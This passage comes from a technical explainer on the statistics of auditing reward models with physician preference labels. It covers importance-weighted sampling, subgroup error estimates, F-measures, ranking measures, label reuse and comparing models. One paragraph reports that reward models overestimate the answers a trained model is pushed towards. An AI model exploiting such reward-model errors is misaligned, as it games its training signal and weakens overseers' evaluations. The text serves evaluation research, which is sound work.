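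π_i ∝ √E[ℓ_i²]/√c_i

so the auditor divides the usual score by the square root of the cost. A pair that takes four times as long should have half the selection probability it would otherwise have.

Suppose that in the worked pool an easy pair takes 20 minutes to label and a hard one 80, and the physicians have 100 hours. Uniform sampling gives about 231 labels and a standard error of 1.70 points. The square-root rule, if it ignores labeling time, makes hard pairs five times as likely to be selected. The physicians then have time for only 145 labels, but the standard error falls to 1.62 points. Dividing each pair's selection probability by the square root of its labeling time lowers the ratio to 2.5, which allows 182 labels and reduces the standard error to 1.53 points. The auditor has to predict the labeling times, for example from the length of the answers, and must keep the original weights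 if a pair takes longer than expected.

### Errors in one part of the pool

An overall average can hide a weakness in one specialty. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model predicted people's preferences in 71% of 120 mathematics pairs but only 57% of 195 coding pairs. The standard errors are about 4 points each. An audit of 200 labels spread over many specialties would give much less precise estimates for each one. If 500 of the 10,000 pairs concern cardiology, a uniform sample would contain about ten of them, and at an error rate of 6.8% the standard error for cardiology would be 8 points. Reserving 50 labels for cardiology would reduce it to 3.6 points.

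The auditor knows which pairs belong to cardiology and how many there are. To estimate the error in a group of N_G pairs from draws over the whole pool, the auditor sets the loss outside the group to zero and divides by N_G instead of N:

R̂_G = (1/M) × Σ_m g_m L_m/(N_G q_m)

where g_m is 1 for a pair in the group and 0 otherwise. This estimate is exactly unbiased. If only the group matters, all the draws should come from it.

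Pairs where the preferred answer has a very high score are also useful to label. Training with a reward model pushes the trained model towards such answers, so errors there are especially harmful. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models overestimated the quality of the answers ranked highest by a ranking model from the same pretraining run. It also found that reward models tend to disagree more as this kind of training continues. An audit of old answers may therefore be a poor guide to new ones, so the pool should include outputs from the model after training.

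### Precision, recall and F-measures

Some developers use a reward model as a filter that flags low-scoring answers as unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged answers that physicians also consider unsafe. The number of flagged answers is known, so precision is an ordinary group average. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the filter flags. Its denominator, the number of unsafe answers, is unknown, so the auditor has to estimate both parts of the ratio. The same is true of the F-measure, which combines the two:

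F = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts unsafe answers that the filter flags, FP counts safe answers that it flags, and FN counts unsafe answers that it misses.

Importance weights make the estimates of the numerator and the denominator unbiased, but the ratio of these estimates has a small bias, as it does with normalised weights. This is because underestimating the denominator raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

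The selection rule also changes. Write the ratio as θ = Σ_i a_i/Σ_i b_i. In large samples, its error behaves like the error in an average of a_i − θb_i, so the best rule is

q_i ∝ √E[(a_i − θb_i)²]

For the F-measure, a_i − θb_i equals 1 − F for a correct flag, −F/2 for a false alarm or a missed unsafe answer, and 0 for a safe answer that the filter does not flag. Sawade and colleagues published a rule of this form for F-measures in a second 2010 paper. Marchant and Rubinstein developed an adaptive version in 2017 to check software that matches duplicate records, and extended it to a wider family of measures in 2021. Because θ is unknown, the auditor starts with a guess and improves it as labels arrive.

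Suppose a filter flags 400 of 10,000 answers, 300 of them correctly, and misses 200 unsafe ones. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F-measure is 67%. The rule makes a flagged answer about seven times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one. With 200 labels, the standard error of the estimated F-measure is about 9.4 points, compared with 12.8 for uniform sampling. The rule therefore nearly halves the number of labels needed for the same standard error, but estimating an F-measure for a rare problem still takes many labels.

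### Measures of ranking

If physicians rate single answers instead of choosing between two, the auditor can check whether the reward model ranks the answers in the same order as the physicians do. Kendall's τ measures this agreement. It scores each pair of answers +1 if the physicians and the model order them the same way and −1 if they order them oppositely, then averages the scores over all pairs. It is a U-statistic, a type of statistic that averages a function over all combinations of items.

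*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active statistical inference to this family. A comparison needs labels on both answers, so its weight is 1/(π_i π_j), or 2,500 if each answer has a 2% chance of selection. To control the variance, the method divides by the sum of the weights and mixes in 30% uniform sampling.

The best selection rule depends on how much an error in one answer's predicted rating would change its comparisons with all the others. Let h_1(y) be the average result of comparing an answer rated y with a random other answer, and let h_1^μ(ŷ) be the same average when predictions replace all the ratings. The rule is

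π_i ∝ √E[(h_1(y_i) − h_1^μ(ŷ_i))²]

A prediction error of a given size can reverse many comparisons in a crowded part of the scale but may reverse few at a sparsely populated end. The method samples in proportion to the average absolute difference, although the theory calls for the root mean square. Zrnic and Candès's experiments depart from the theory in a similar way.

In one test, the team estimated Kendall's τ between human labels of news articles' political leaning and labels from GPT-3.5. The method needed about 20% fewer labels than uniform sampling without predictions, and 10% fewer than uniform sampling with the same predictions. For a measure of income inequality, it needed about 60% fewer labels than uniform sampling without predictions. The intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, as intended.

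### Reusing labels for another reward model

A physician's choice between two answers does not depend on which reward model is being audited. The auditor can therefore reuse labels selected for one reward model to evaluate another on the same pool. The auditor keeps the weights, recalculates each loss with the new model's preferences, and gets an unbiased estimate. This requires a record of every selection probability and, for LURE, the order of the draws.

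Reusing the labels to test a second reward model may give a less precise estimate, because the sampling probabilities reflect the first model's weaknesses. Suppose the second model also has an error rate of 6.8%, but its errors are spread evenly over the easy and hard pairs. With 200 labels drawn by the first model's square-root rule, the standard error is 2.04 percentage points, compared with 1.31 for the first model and 1.78 for uniform sampling. Sampling a larger share of pairs uniformly is worthwhile if the auditor expects to reuse the labels. If the developer trains the second model on the labels, they lose their value as a test, because the model will do better on those pairs than on the rest of the pool.

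### Choosing between reward models

Comparing two reward models can take far fewer labels than measuring the error rate of either one. When both models prefer the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. The auditor needs no labels to find the pairs on which the models disagree. Exactly one model is right on each of these pairs, so the squared difference in loss is always 1 and uniform sampling is best.

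If two models differ on 800 of the 10,000 pairs, a uniform sample of 200 from the whole pool contains only about 16 labels that help compare them, and the estimated difference in error rates has a standard error of 2 points. Drawing all 200 from the 800 reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points. If physicians side with the second model on 55% of the 800 pairs, its error rate is 0.8 points lower, and even this audit would not reliably show which model is better. *Wrong Together* gives another reason to prefer comparisons, because it found that disagreement between models was a better warning of errors in comparisons than of errors in absolute levels.

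With many candidates, the useful pairs are those on which the models that could still be the best disagree. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that each language model is the best and update it after every label. They then choose the question on which the models most likely to be the best give the least similar answers. For reward models, this means choosing the pair on which the candidates, weighted by their probability of being the best, split most evenly between the two answers.

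In tests on 23 datasets with 156 language models, the method found the best model with fewer labels than the strongest baseline on every dataset, and the largest reduction was 82%. The method always selects the highest-ranked question, so the auditor needs a separate weighted sample to estimate the chosen model's error rate without bias.
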